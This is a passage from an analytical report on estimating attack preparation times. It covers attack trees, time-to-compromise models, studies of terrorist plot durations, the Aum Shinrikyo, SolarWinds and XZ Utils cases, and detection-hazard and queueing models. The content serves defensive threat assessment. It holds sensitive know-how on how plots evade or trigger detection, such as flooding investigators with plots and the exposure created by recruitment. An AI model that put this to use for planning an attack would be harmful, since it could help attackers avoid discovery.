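minimum time = the smallest value of t(O) over all successful attacks

The first line is the critical path of one attack, and the second picks the attack whose critical path is shortest.

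Working up the tree one junction at a time can give the wrong answer when branches share a step. In another example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, the attacker needs both A followed by B and B followed by C, and the steps take 2, 3 and 4 units of time. The branches take 5 and 7 units separately, so this approach gives 7. But the attacker performs B only once, after A and before C, so the true minimum is 9. They developed a method that handles such cases and tested it on 2,400 artificial trees, because companies usually keep real ones confidential. The tests measure how quickly the method calculates an answer, not whether the durations in a real tree would be right.

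The minimum time is also a best case. For the five-step project it is 26 weeks, and the actor has only a 50% chance of finishing that quickly. *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015) addresses a more useful question, which is how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given time. This requires a probability as well as a duration for each step, so the analyst has even more numbers to justify.

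### Time-to-compromise models

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005; published 2006), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, tried to calculate one part of preparation time from data about the target. This part, "time-to-compromise", is the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of control over one component of a computer system. It excludes planning, recruitment and most acquisition.

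The main inputs are the number of known vulnerabilities in the component and the attacker's skill. The model then combines three situations:

- The attacker already has a tool that works against a known vulnerability. This takes one working day.
- The attacker has no ready tool but can find or write one. This takes 5.8 days for each vulnerability the attacker tries.
- The attacker can't use any known vulnerability and has to discover a new one or wait for somebody else to do so.

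If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the expected times for these situations, the overall estimate is:

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

P₁ is the chance that the attacker has a ready tool, and u is the chance that none of the known vulnerabilities is usable. McQueen and colleagues calculate them, and the waiting time, as follows:

P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

u = (1 − f)^v

t₃ = (1/f − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

Here v is the number of known vulnerabilities in the component, and k is the number of vulnerabilities in a public database, which is 9,447. The number of tools the attacker has, m, runs from 50 for a novice to 450 for an expert. The share of vulnerabilities that the attacker can use, f, runs from 15% to 100%. The figure 30.42 is the average number of days between new discoveries.

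An expert who faces 19 known vulnerabilities has about a 60% chance of owning a ready tool, and u is zero because an expert can use everything. The estimate is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 5.8), or about 2.9 days. McQueen and colleagues applied the model to the most exposed component of a small industrial control system before and after a security upgrade, and also to the hypothetical case in which it had no known vulnerabilities:

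| Attacker | 19 known vulnerabilities | 11 known vulnerabilities | None known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

Fixing eight of the 19 vulnerabilities delays the expert by less than a day, but fixing all 19 adds a delay of 18 days, because even an expert then has to find a new weakness or wait for one.

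The inputs are the weak point. McQueen and colleagues chose one working day for t₁ "somewhat arbitrarily", after an experiment in which pairs of non-professional attackers took about four hours. They based the values of f on one expert's judgement of 20 vulnerabilities. They took the novice's figure of 50 tools from a website, and derived the figures for more skilled attackers by assuming that the number of tools increases exponentially with skill. They stated that they had not validated the resulting times.

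The model also adds person-time to calendar time, so its total measures neither. Eight hours of work split between two people can take four hours on the calendar, whereas 5.8 days is the average calendar time between the announcement of a vulnerability and the appearance of a tool.

*The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) identifies several mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the time-to-compromise metric and proposes a revised version. The novice estimates look especially doubtful. An attacker who can use 15% of 19 vulnerabilities, and tries the 19 in random order, should need about five tries to find one that works. With the other published inputs, that gives roughly 34 days instead of 55.5.

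Newer data don't remove the difficulty. *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, 2022) keeps the model's three-part structure but updates its inputs. It replaces the 5.8 days with a range from 6 days for an expert to 37 for a novice, and recalculates the time between discoveries for each type of product and attack. For unauthorised access to one type of operator's control panel, it estimates 5 days for an expert, 15 for an intermediate attacker, 97 for a beginner and 3,594 for a novice.

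The novice's figure of almost ten years comes mostly from one input, the average gap between vulnerability discoveries. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt used 322 days, the average for that product and type of attack. The average across their whole dataset was 3.21 days, and using it in the same formula reduces the novice's time to about ten weeks. Either choice is defensible, since the narrow category is more relevant but contains only ten vulnerabilities.

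Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt knew of no readily available data on how long real attacks take, so they compared their results with another model's estimates of how often six attacks would succeed. The results agreed only loosely, as the attack with the longest estimated time ranked third for frequency of success. They suggested timing participants in hacking competitions instead. This would measure the time some technical steps take, but competitions leave out planning, recruitment and most of the waiting.

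## How long recorded operations took

Assessors can use records of past operations to check estimates built up from individual steps. The main difficulty is deciding when each operation began. Court files often show when somebody bought a gun or visited a target, but they rarely show when that person decided to attack.

### Thirty jihadi plots against Americans

*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) covers 35 plots to attack Americans that ended between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. Kaplan found 26 of them in a New York University database of federal terrorism prosecutions and nine in an earlier study of plots against the country. Police arrested the suspects in 28 cases, and the other seven ended in an attempted or completed attack.

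Kaplan estimated a range of dates for the start of each plot rather than an exact day. He searched indictments, affidavits and news reports for an early date, before which the plot probably hadn't started, and a late date, by which it clearly had. For a group that formed in a California prison, the early date was 1 December 2004, because in that month one member told another to recruit people and acquire weapons. The late date was 19 May 2005, when a third member began researching a target online. For a plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, Kaplan used a firearms training trip as the early date and a scouting visit to the base as the late one.

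He could set both dates for 30 of the 35 plots. The last column here follows from his dates:

| Plot | Early start | Late start | Arrest | Possible duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockford shopping centre | 1 September 2006 | 29 November 2006 | 6 December 2006 | 7 to 96 days |
| California prison group | 1 December 2004 | 19 May 2005 | 31 August 2005 | 104 to 273 days |
| Fort Dix | 3 January 2006 | 11 August 2006 | 7 May 2007 | 269 to 489 days |
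| Columbus shopping mall | 1 January 2000 | 6 August 2002 | 28 November 2003 | 479 to 1,427 days |

To turn these ranges into one estimate, Kaplan assumed that a plot was equally likely to have begun on any day between its two dates. Let a be the early start, b the late start and c the end, and let S(x) be the proportion of all plots that last longer than x days. The likelihood of observing a given plot is then:

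[S(c − b) − S(c − a)] / (b − a)

For the California group, the top line is the share of plots lasting between 104 and 273 days. Kaplan looked for the curve S that made all 30 observations together as likely as possible.

Kaplan also had to correct for the limits of the study period. A plot that began in January 2011 could enter the sample only if it ended within six months, so the sampled plots that began late are unusually short. A plot that began in early 2000 could enter only if it lasted beyond 11 September 2001, which favours long plots. He therefore divided each plot's likelihood by the chance that a plot with the same start date would end inside the study period.

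The curve he chose treats a plot as two phases with the same average length. In the first the plotters settle on a target and a method, and in the second they arrange the attack and carry it out, unless the police stop them. The formula is:

S(x) = (1 + μx)e^(−μx), with μ = 0.00741 per day

The mean plot duration is 2/μ, or 270 days, with a standard error of 41 days. Kaplan estimated that 95% of plots last between 33 and 750 days. A second calculation that assumed no particular shape for the curve gave a mean of 268 days, so the two-phase assumption makes little difference to the average.

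The formula also gives the share of plots that pass various lengths:

| Length | Share of plots that last longer |
|---|---|
| One month | 98% |
| Six months | 61% |
| One year | 25% |
| Two years | 3% |

Kaplan measured these durations up to the attack or the arrest, whichever came first, and most of his plots ended in arrest. A plot that needed 300 days but was broken up by police on day 200 is recorded as 200 days. For the plots that ended in arrest, the time needed to prepare was therefore probably longer than the time recorded.

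Kaplan also left out plots that fizzled out on their own. This makes sense for his purpose, which was to estimate how many serious plots were under way at once. But it means his data omit people who give up after three weeks, who are the best evidence of short time horizons.

### Other offenders and other starting points

*Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021), a larger study for the US National Institute of Justice, covers many kinds of terrorism. It used federal court records to link preparatory acts to incidents between 1980 and October 2016. For the 272 incidents with usable dates, the planning cycle averaged 309.6 days, with a median of 108.

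A few very long plots account for the gap between the median and the mean of ten months. The longest took 2,438 days, or more than six and a half years. *Terrorism Databases for Analysis*, which summarises earlier work on the same database, states that terrorists typically began preparing three to four months before the planned incident. That agrees with the median, which describes an ordinary plot better than the mean does.

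The type of group makes a large difference:

| Type of group | Up to 20 days | 21 to 95 days | 96 to 285 days | 286 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 50% | 21% | 18% | 11% |
| Far-right | 22% | 31% | 24% | 23% |
| Far-left | 7% | 15% | 22% | 56% |
| Al-Qaeda and affiliated movements | 7% | 17% | 38% | 38% |
| Islamic State (ISIS) | 29% | 52% | 19% | 0% |

Much of this seems to reflect the kind of attack each group chose. Smith and colleagues graded incidents by the sophistication of the weapon. About half of the least sophisticated incidents took 20 days or less, compared with 6% of the most sophisticated. Nearly all the environmental incidents were in the least sophisticated category.

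A 2008 article from the National Institute of Justice describes one such group, "The Family", which had at least 16 members and carried out 21 incidents, including the arson of a ski resort in Colorado. Members did 85% of their known preparation within six days of the planned attack. They inspected the target, bought materials locally and chose a place nearby to assemble the device. Preparation was short despite the group's size because the attacks were simple.

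In the same article, ten attacks by international terrorists took an average of 92 days to prepare, while environmental attacks took an average of 14. The article warns that a few extreme cases can distort these averages, citing Islamic extremists who spent several years on a plot against New York landmarks. With only ten international attacks, one such plot could change the average by months.

Planning time also varies widely among lone actors, and some plan for months. In Smith and colleagues' data, 19% of single offenders had a planning cycle of 20 days or less, while 23% took 286 days or more. Groups of four or more had a larger share of very long cycles, at 31%, and a slightly larger share of very short ones. An assessor who knows only that an attacker is working alone therefore knows fairly little about how long the attacker will take.

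The Smith study measures preparation time differently from Kaplan's. It starts with preparatory acts that can be dated from court records or news reports, so it misses any earlier period of private thought. It ends on the date of the incident, or on the planned date if the incident never happened. Using the planned date avoids ending the measurement at the arrest, but it relies on the plotters' own schedule, and a group that intended to strike in June might not have been ready until October.

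#### Active shooters

Shorter periods are common among people who attack with guns. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) report, covers 63 attackers from 2000 to 2013. The researchers could estimate planning time for 34 of them, of whom 26 (77%) had planned for a week or longer. The sample excludes attacks that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that escalated, so the proportion among all shooters would be lower.

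Silver and colleagues separated planning from preparing. Planning covered the decision to use violence, the choice of target and the practical arrangements, while preparing meant only getting the means, such as a gun, ammunition or body armour. Of the attackers whose timing was known, 46% spent a week or longer preparing. Preparation time in this report includes both planning and preparing, so the planning figure is the closer match.

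Many of these attackers also had little need to acquire a gun or scout the site once they had decided to attack. Thirty-five per cent already owned a gun that they didn't appear to have bought for the purpose, and 73% had a known connection with the place they attacked.

#### Nine phases and three possible clocks

Freeman, Tucker and Merten (2010), in *Pathways to Terror*, show how much the result depends on the starting point. They divided 23 cases into nine phases and found that these fell roughly into three stages:

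- Networking, training and general planning usually took place a year or more before the attack.
- Recruitment and financing came between six months and about a year before.
- Detailed planning, weapons procurement and the final logistical and operational preparations mostly came in the last few months.

An analyst could truthfully say that one of these attacks took several years, one year or three months, depending on when the count starts. Preparation time starts at the decision to attack, so earlier friendships and training don't count. Freeman and colleagues place that decision in the general planning phase.

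Eight of the 23 cases were second or later attacks by the same group, and their lead times were shorter because the group had already built its capability. The final stage still began several months before the attack, sometimes ten to twelve.

Freeman and colleagues warn that they didn't choose their cases at random. They wanted well-documented cases that varied as much as possible, and they included some very large attacks, such as those of 11 September 2001. The sample is useful for learning the order in which things happen, but it can't give a reliable average time for terrorists in general.

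The four main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Usable cases | Clock starts | Clock stops | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 30 jihadi plots | Estimated decision to attack | Attack, attempt or arrest | Mean of 270 days |
| Smith and colleagues | 272 incidents of several types | Dated preparatory acts | Actual or planned incident | Median of 108 days, mean of 310 |
| Silver and colleagues | 34 active shooters | Decision to use violence | Shooting | 77% planned for at least a week |
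| Freeman and colleagues | 23 mixed cases, some with gaps | Any of nine phases | Attack | Last stage typically a few months |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake because the studies count different people and different stretches of time. An assessor should pick the study whose actors and attacks most resemble those being assessed.

### Aum Shinrikyo

These samples provide little information about technically difficult projects, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried to develop biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the two efforts in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly from interviews with imprisoned members.

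The biological work began in 1990, the year the group's candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election. Members attempted attacks that year, again in 1993, and for the last time in March 1995. No deaths are known from these attempts. After about five years, with plenty of money and little police interference, the group still had no working biological weapon.

Impatience doesn't explain this failure. The group's leader, Shoko Asahara, relied on loyal followers instead of outside specialists, and secrecy limited the number of people who could spot a mistake. Members also seem to have had trouble working out why attempts failed, so more time probably did little to help them.

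The group's chemical work went faster. It began in 1993 under a follower with a graduate degree in chemistry and produced small quantities of a weapon by the end of that year. Early assassination attempts failed. In June 1994, members attacked a residential area in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring an eighth who died years later. The first deaths came a little over a year after the work started.

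Asahara wanted to produce far more. The group built a large plant, but accidents and equipment faults delayed it, and it never worked as intended. After a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that investigators had found chemical traces near the group's compound, the group got rid of most of its stock and hid the plant's purpose.

In March 1995, when Aum Shinrikyo expected a police raid, its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered an attack on the Tokyo subway. Members made a new batch of sarin within days, and the attack on 20 March killed more than a dozen people and injured many others.

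That attack took days to prepare, counting from the order, but about two years counting from the start of the chemical programme. The shorter figure would be badly misleading about a new group, because Aum's members were repeating work they had already learned to do. But it is a good guide to what Aum could do by 1995, and an assessor who had assumed that every chemical attack needs two years would have missed the danger.

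### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company that makes network management software. Hackers secretly altered one of its products so that customers who installed an ordinary update also installed a hidden way in for the attackers. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

According to a timeline that the company published in January 2021, the operation went through these stages:

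- On 4 September 2019, the attackers had access to the company's systems.
- From 12 September to 4 November, they ran a trial with harmless changes.
- On 20 February 2020, they put the real version in place.
- On 26 March, the altered update became available to customers.
- On 12 December, the company learned of the intrusion.

The first known access came 204 days before the release. The company's chief executive said in May 2021 that the attackers might have been inside as early as January 2019, which would be about fourteen months before the release. Neither date shows when the attackers chose the company as a target or how long they had spent on tools and planning.

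Part of the delay looks like caution, since the trial of nearly eight weeks presumably let the attackers find out whether anybody would notice. More than three months then passed before they put the real version in place. The public timeline doesn't explain that gap, and the attackers may have been refining their code or working on something else. They then had to wait for the company to release an update.

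It isn't obvious when preparation ended. About 18,000 customers received the altered software, but the attackers went on to break into far fewer, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. If the purpose was to spy on those organisations, the March release was still part of the preparation. An assessor who only wants to know when the software became dangerous to customers would treat preparation as ending in March.

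### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free data compression package included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years, one volunteer did most of the maintenance. An actor using the name "Jia Tan" gained his trust and eventually added a backdoor. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) traces the operation through public messages and code. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless contribution on 29 October 2021. In spring 2022, other accounts began complaining that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer to accept help. These accounts had little other history, and many observers think they were part of the operation.

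By early 2023 Jia Tan could add changes to the software directly, and in March Jia Tan released a version of it. The first version with the backdoor appeared on 24 February 2024, 848 days after the first contribution. On 29 March, 34 days later, the engineer Andres Freund announced that he had found the backdoor. He had been investigating why logins on his computer were taking about half a second longer than they should.

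Most of those 848 days went into becoming trusted. More staff couldn't have sped this up much, because the maintainer had to see the same person contribute usefully over time. The pressure from other accounts may have been an attempt to shorten the wait. The total hours worked could have been modest, since someone can contribute to a volunteer project for a few hours a week and still need two years to be put in charge of a release.

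Some observers speculated that the attacker rushed the end of the operation because developers of another program were planning a change that would have made the backdoor ineffective. If so, an actor prepared to work for more than two years still faced a deadline set by others.

On Kaplan's curve, only about 1.4% of US jihadi plots last longer than 848 days. That percentage shouldn't be applied to actors who infiltrate software projects, because two or three years may be quite normal for an operation that depends on earning trust. An assessor who applied it would treat the XZ operation as extremely unusual.

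### How known cases distort the picture

Researchers can measure only the operations that somebody discovered. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, a research brief from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues for studying failed and foiled plots as well as completed attacks, because understanding what adversaries intended and what they could do requires both. That widens the sample considerably but still leaves out plans that ended before anybody noticed them.

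Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 groups begin an operation that takes twelve months. Sixty give up after one month and leave no trace, the police arrest 30 after eight months, and ten carry out the attack after twelve. The 40 known cases have an average duration of nine months:

[(30 × 8) + (10 × 12)] / 40 = 9

The recorded average for all 100 groups is 4.2 months, but the operation takes twelve months. The average is therefore too short to use as an estimate of the work, and it is also longer than most groups keep going.

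Arrested plotters may also differ from successful attackers. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016), in *American jihadi terrorism*, compared homicides with unsuccessful plots in the United States between 1990 and 2014. Bombs were the chosen weapon in 67% of the unsuccessful plots but only 8% of the homicides, excluding one series of sniper killings that dominated the data. Gruenewald and colleagues doubted that the people police stop are the same sort as those who succeed.

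Kaplan's dates suggest the same thing. If each plot began halfway between its early and late dates, the 25 plots that ended in arrest lasted an average of about 295 days, and the five that reached an attempt or an attack averaged about 190. Five cases are too few to rule out chance, and two of them were shootings, which can need less preparation than a bomb. But the comparison suggests that a sample of mostly arrests may overstate how long successful attackers take.

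#### Informants and undercover agents

Gruenewald and colleagues found that confidential informants played a part in more than 64% of the unsuccessful plots and undercover agents in 42%. Their involvement can lengthen or shorten a plot.

An informant can shorten preparation by providing something the plotters would have struggled to get. In the 2010 plot against a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon, undercover FBI agents supplied a fake bomb. The plot lasted between 99 and 482 days by Kaplan's dates, but neither figure shows how long the plotter would have needed without the agents. He might have taken years, chosen a simpler attack or done nothing.

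The police can also lengthen a plot they have under control by letting it continue while they gather evidence or look for accomplices. If they think they might lose control, they may make arrests long before the plotters are ready. The date of an arrest therefore depends on the needs of the investigation as well as the progress of the plot.

Freeman and colleagues estimated how much longer preparation would have lasted in the Fort Dix plot and a 2007 plot against John F. Kennedy Airport if arrests had not stopped them. Based on earlier cases, they judged that each attack would probably have come two to four months after the arrests. This assumes that the plots would have followed the usual pattern, an assumption they called "big and perhaps problematic". If they were right, the Fort Dix plot would have lasted between eleven and twenty months instead of the nine to sixteen that Kaplan's dates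 allow.

#### Operations that nobody finds

The record can omit groups that abandoned their plans unnoticed and intelligence services that succeeded without being discovered. The second omission matters more for estimates of state activity, because terrorists usually want their attacks to be seen, while spies prefer that their victims never find out. The SolarWinds attackers kept their access hidden for more than eight months after releasing the compromised update, and the XZ backdoor was discovered because one engineer investigated a small delay.

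The operations missing from the public record probably include some of the longest and most careful ones, since threat actors are often patient in order to avoid attention. They could also include short intrusions that ended before anyone looked. Nobody can determine from public cases alone which kind is more common, and an assessor should be reluctant to treat the longest known operation as the longest possible.

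### Whether plots have become shorter

In Kaplan's data, US jihadi plots seem to have become shorter during the decade he studied. With the same midpoints as before, the first 15 plots to end lasted an average of about 371 days and the last 15 about 184. The median also fell, from 329 days to 179, so the change isn't due only to the two plots that lasted more than two years.

This rough comparison omits Kaplan's statistical corrections and can't distinguish plotters working faster from police arresting them sooner. After 2001 the FBI made preventing terrorism its top priority and gained wider powers to investigate suspects. Earlier arrests would shorten the recorded durations even if plotters worked at the same pace.

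The later data from Smith and colleagues show a similar difference between two kinds of jihadi group. About 81% of ISIS plots had planning cycles of 95 days or less, compared with about 24% of those linked to al-Qaeda. ISIS plotters also prepared over a shorter period, and more than half of their scouting took place within ten days of the planned attack.

Some of that difference could come from the study's cut-off date. The data include ISIS plots only from 2013, and collection stopped in October 2016, when many court cases were still open. A plot that began in 2015 and needed two years would appear only if police had found it before collection stopped. The al-Qaeda cases had far longer to come to light. Kaplan's method corrects for this kind of limit, but the ISIS percentages are uncorrected and rest on only about thirty plots.

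Both datasets also stop too early to show what has happened since 2016. Researchers using newer data would have to compare similar attacks, because the mix of attackers changes over time. The far-left groups in the Smith data had the longest planning cycles, and such groups have become less common in the United States. The average planning time for all terrorism could therefore fall even if every type of group took as long as before.

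## Why longer preparation raises the chance of being caught

Extra time lets an actor learn, repeat failed steps and wait for a better opportunity. It also gives police, relatives and suppliers longer to notice that something is wrong. Analysts can describe this risk with a detection hazard, the chance per unit of time that somebody discovers an operation still in preparation.

In the simplest model the hazard stays constant. If h is the hazard and T is the preparation time, the chance of staying undetected throughout is:

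exp(−hT)

A 5% chance of discovery each month corresponds to h = 0.051 per month and gives these results:

| Preparation time | Chance of staying undetected |
|---|---|
| Three months | 86% |
| Six months | 74% |
| One year | 54% |
| Two years | 29% |

The same hazard changes what patience is worth in the five-step project described earlier, where each ten-week attempt at building has a 50% chance of success:

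| Actor gives up after | Chance of finishing, no risk of discovery | Chance of finishing, 5% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 50% | 37% |
| 36 weeks | 75% | 53% |
| 46 weeks | 87.5% | 60% |
| 56 weeks | 93.75% | 64% |
| Never | 100% | 66% |

An actor that never gives up always finishes eventually if there is no risk of discovery, but the 5% risk reduces its chance of finishing to two in three. At that risk, most of the benefit of patience comes from the second and third attempts.

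An actor that has failed three times may still have reason to continue. If the hazard is constant, the risk it has already run doesn't change its chance of being caught in the weeks ahead. It now has a 42% chance of building the product on the fourth attempt and getting through the four weeks of testing undetected. At the start, its chance of finishing with a single attempt was only 37%, because planning and acquisition still lay ahead.

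### Plots and agents as a queue

A constant hazard doesn't account for the people searching for plots. Kaplan's *Terror Queues* (2010) includes them by adapting queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Businesses use queueing models for restaurants and telephone lines, according to IIASA's *modeling terrorism* (2014), an account of a talk Kaplan gave at that research institute. In Kaplan's model, the customers are terror plots and the servers are undercover agents or informants. Unlike ordinary customers, plotters try to avoid the servers, so the agents have to look for them.

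In slides on the model, Kaplan follows the plots through these steps:

- New plots begin at an average rate α.
- Every plot starts out undetected. X is the number of undetected plots at any moment.
- Some undetected plots end in an attack. Each does so at rate μ, so a plot that nobody disturbs lasts 1/μ on average.
- Agents detect others. There are f agents, of whom Y are busy and f − Y are free to search. Each free agent finds any given plot at rate δ.
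- An agent who detects a plot stays on it until the authorities interdict it, meaning that they stop it. This happens at rate ρ. The model assumes that a detected plot never succeeds.

Once the numbers settle down, plots enter and leave each group at the same rate:

α = μX + δ(f − Y)X

δ(f − Y)X = ρY

The first line sets new plots equal to attacks plus detections, and the second sets detections equal to interdictions. The solutions approximate the long-run averages.

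Some invented figures show what each part does. Suppose ten plots begin each year, an undisturbed plot takes one year, and an interdiction takes six months. There are 18 agents, and each free agent finds a given plot at a rate of 0.1 per year. The table changes one figure at a time:

| Case | Plots stopped per year | Attacks per year | Undetected plots at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
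| Twice as many agents | 7.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Each agent detects twice as fast | 7.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Interdiction takes three months | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Plots take two years | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

Doubling the time a plot needs prevents as many attacks as doubling the speed of detection. A defender who can't find plots faster can therefore get the same benefit by slowing their preparation, for instance by making a necessary material harder to obtain. However, this leaves twice as many plots undetected at any given moment as doubling the speed of detection would.

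Extra agents bring diminishing returns, as Kaplan also found. In this example, doubling the number of agents from 18 to 36 stops another 1.6 plots a year, while doubling it again to 72 stops only 1.1 more.

The detection hazard for one plot in this model is δ(f − Y), so it falls when agents are busy with other plots, which an attacker might try to exploit. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) cites a press report that some security officials suspected al-Qaeda of flooding Britain with plots to overwhelm its defences. False leads can have the same effect unintentionally. The FBI documented about 108,000 potential terrorist threats between July 2004 and November 2007, and found that the overwhelming majority had no connection to terrorism.

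Kaplan's model can also use the number of an agency's busy agents, which the agency knows, to calculate the expected number of undetected plots. The estimate depends on δ, however, and an agency can't easily measure how fast it finds plots without knowing how many it misses.

### How many plots are under way at once

A simpler calculation needs no information about agents. Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, states that:

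plots under way = rate of new plots × mean duration

Kaplan applied it to the 30 US jihadi plots whose durations he had estimated. They ended over 9.8 years, which is 3.06 a year, and he assumed that new plots began at the same rate. With a mean duration of 0.74 years, the average number under way was:

3.06 × 0.74 = 2.26

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.42 to 3.6. Scaling the estimate up to include the five plots without usable start dates gives 2.64.

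If plots took twice as long and began just as often, twice as many would be under way at any time. But this relationship doesn't show how many of them the police would find. The estimate and the data behind it also leave out people who quietly gave up.

Kaplan points out that a figure this low could mean either that the United States was spending too much on counterterrorism or that the spending was the reason there were so few plots. The estimate can't settle which is right, because it doesn't show how many plots there would have been with less spending.

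### How plots come to light

Dahl collected 176 plots and attacks against American targets that failed between 1987 and October 2010. Fifteen reached an attempt, the plotters called off nine, and 24 failed for unclear reasons. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128, of which 89 were domestic and 39 overseas.

Dahl then recorded what had helped to stop each plot. Some plots appear in more than one row:

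| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic (89) | Overseas (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Tips, informants or undercover agents | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with police | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

People supplied the useful information in about three-quarters of the domestic cases. Dahl concluded that precise information about a particular plot usually matters more than clever analysis of scattered clues. The chance of detection at any given time therefore depends heavily on how often plotters deal with people who might report them.

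Several of his cases began with an ordinary contact of this kind. Four men accused of planning to attack a synagogue in the Bronx apparently came to light when they tried to recruit an informant. A petrol station robbery led police to another group near Los Angeles. In January 2006, the Fort Dix plotters asked an electronics shop to copy a video of their weapons training to DVD, and an employee who watched it called the police.

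The Fort Dix case also shows that discovery can come long before an arrest. The FBI watched the group for 15 months and arrested its members in May 2007, after two of them tried to buy machine guns from an informant. Kaplan's earliest possible start date for the plot is 3 January 2006, so the authorities may have known about the group within weeks of its decision to attack. Using the arrest date to estimate the hazard would wrongly treat the plot as hidden for most of its duration.

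Dahl acknowledges that covering only failed plots is an important limit of his study. Informants may also have been close to some groups that went on to attack successfully. The figures show how the authorities stopped past plots, but they can't be used to estimate the chance that a tip or an informant will expose a new one.

### How group size adds to the risk

Every additional member is another person who might talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this risk to test whether large scientific conspiracies could stay secret. If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a year, the yearly hazard φ and the chance L of exposure within t years are:

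φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

The model includes deliberate and accidental leaks by insiders, but not discovery by outsiders. Grimes estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out:

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
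| Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

With the lowest value of p, a conspiracy can have at most 2,531 members and keep the chance of a leak within 5% over five years, or 1,257 members over ten. Doubling the time roughly halves the maximum membership because φ is close to pN when p is this small. In practice, the risk depends on the number of members multiplied by the number of years.

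Hiring more people therefore doesn't reduce the risk of a leak unless it shortens the work proportionally. In the five-step project, a lone actor who can't overlap any steps needs 32 weeks and a pair needs 26. Let e be the weekly hazard from outsiders and m the extra hazard from each member. The total hazard over the whole project is then:

- One person: 32 × (e + m)
- Two people: 26 × (e + 2m)

The pair is safer only if m is less than 0.3e. A third member saves no time, and so only adds risk.

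Grimes's estimates of p are much weaker than the general argument. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only three conspiracies, all of them exposed, and nobody knows how many others stayed secret, so his estimates could be too high. Grimes also counted whole workforces, such as all 30,000 NSA employees, although far fewer people would have known the secret, which makes his estimates too low. He accepts both points but thinks his estimates are still conservative overall.

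The three cases also differ from one another and from terrorist plots. Researchers published the Tuskegee study's results in medical journals, so the study was hardly secret in the usual sense. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the scandals were not conspirators. Hagen partly defends Grimes on this point, because those people did work inside the institutions concerned.

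Readers found a mathematical error soon after publication. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), nmrqip pointed out that in some of the curves, the chance that exposure had already happened fell as members died, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced φt with the hazard added up over time, which didn't change the results for groups of constant size.

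The published values of p give implausibly low risks for a small group of attackers. Ten people working for two years would have between a 0.008% and a 0.5% chance of a leak. A government employee keeping a secret can carry on with an ordinary job, while plotters have to find weapons, money and recruits, and may frighten people close to them. It seems better to keep Grimes's reasoning about people and years but estimate the leak rate from groups that resemble the one being assessed.

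Hagen also draws on the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy can be exposed without having failed, because many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. An attacker who expects to die or escape may not mind if investigators learn everything the next day. In that case, the hazard of exposure matters only until the attack. A spy who wants to keep using stolen access has to stay hidden much longer.

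### When the risk changes over time

All these calculations are less reliable if the hazard varies. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper with the same leak model, describes the process as "memoryless", meaning a secret is as likely to come out in its tenth year as in its first.

Kaplan's data on US plots fit a two-phase model significantly better than one in which plots end at a constant rate (p = 0.006). On his final curve, about 2% of plots end in their first 30 days. Of those that have lasted six months, 12% end in the next 30 days, and of those that have lasted a year, 15% do.

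These rates count both attacks and arrests, so they don't prove that detection becomes more likely with time. Plots may end more often later partly because the plotters are ready to attack. But most of the plots Kaplan studied ended in arrest, so it's plausible that the police had less to notice at the beginning.

A more realistic model might separate the exposed moments from the quiet periods. Recruitment and purchases bring an actor into contact with strangers, while private study or waiting may not. Suppose an operation has three exposed steps, each with a 15% chance of discovery, and a background risk of only 0.5% a month. The chance of staying undetected for a year is:

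0.85³ × 0.995¹² = 58%

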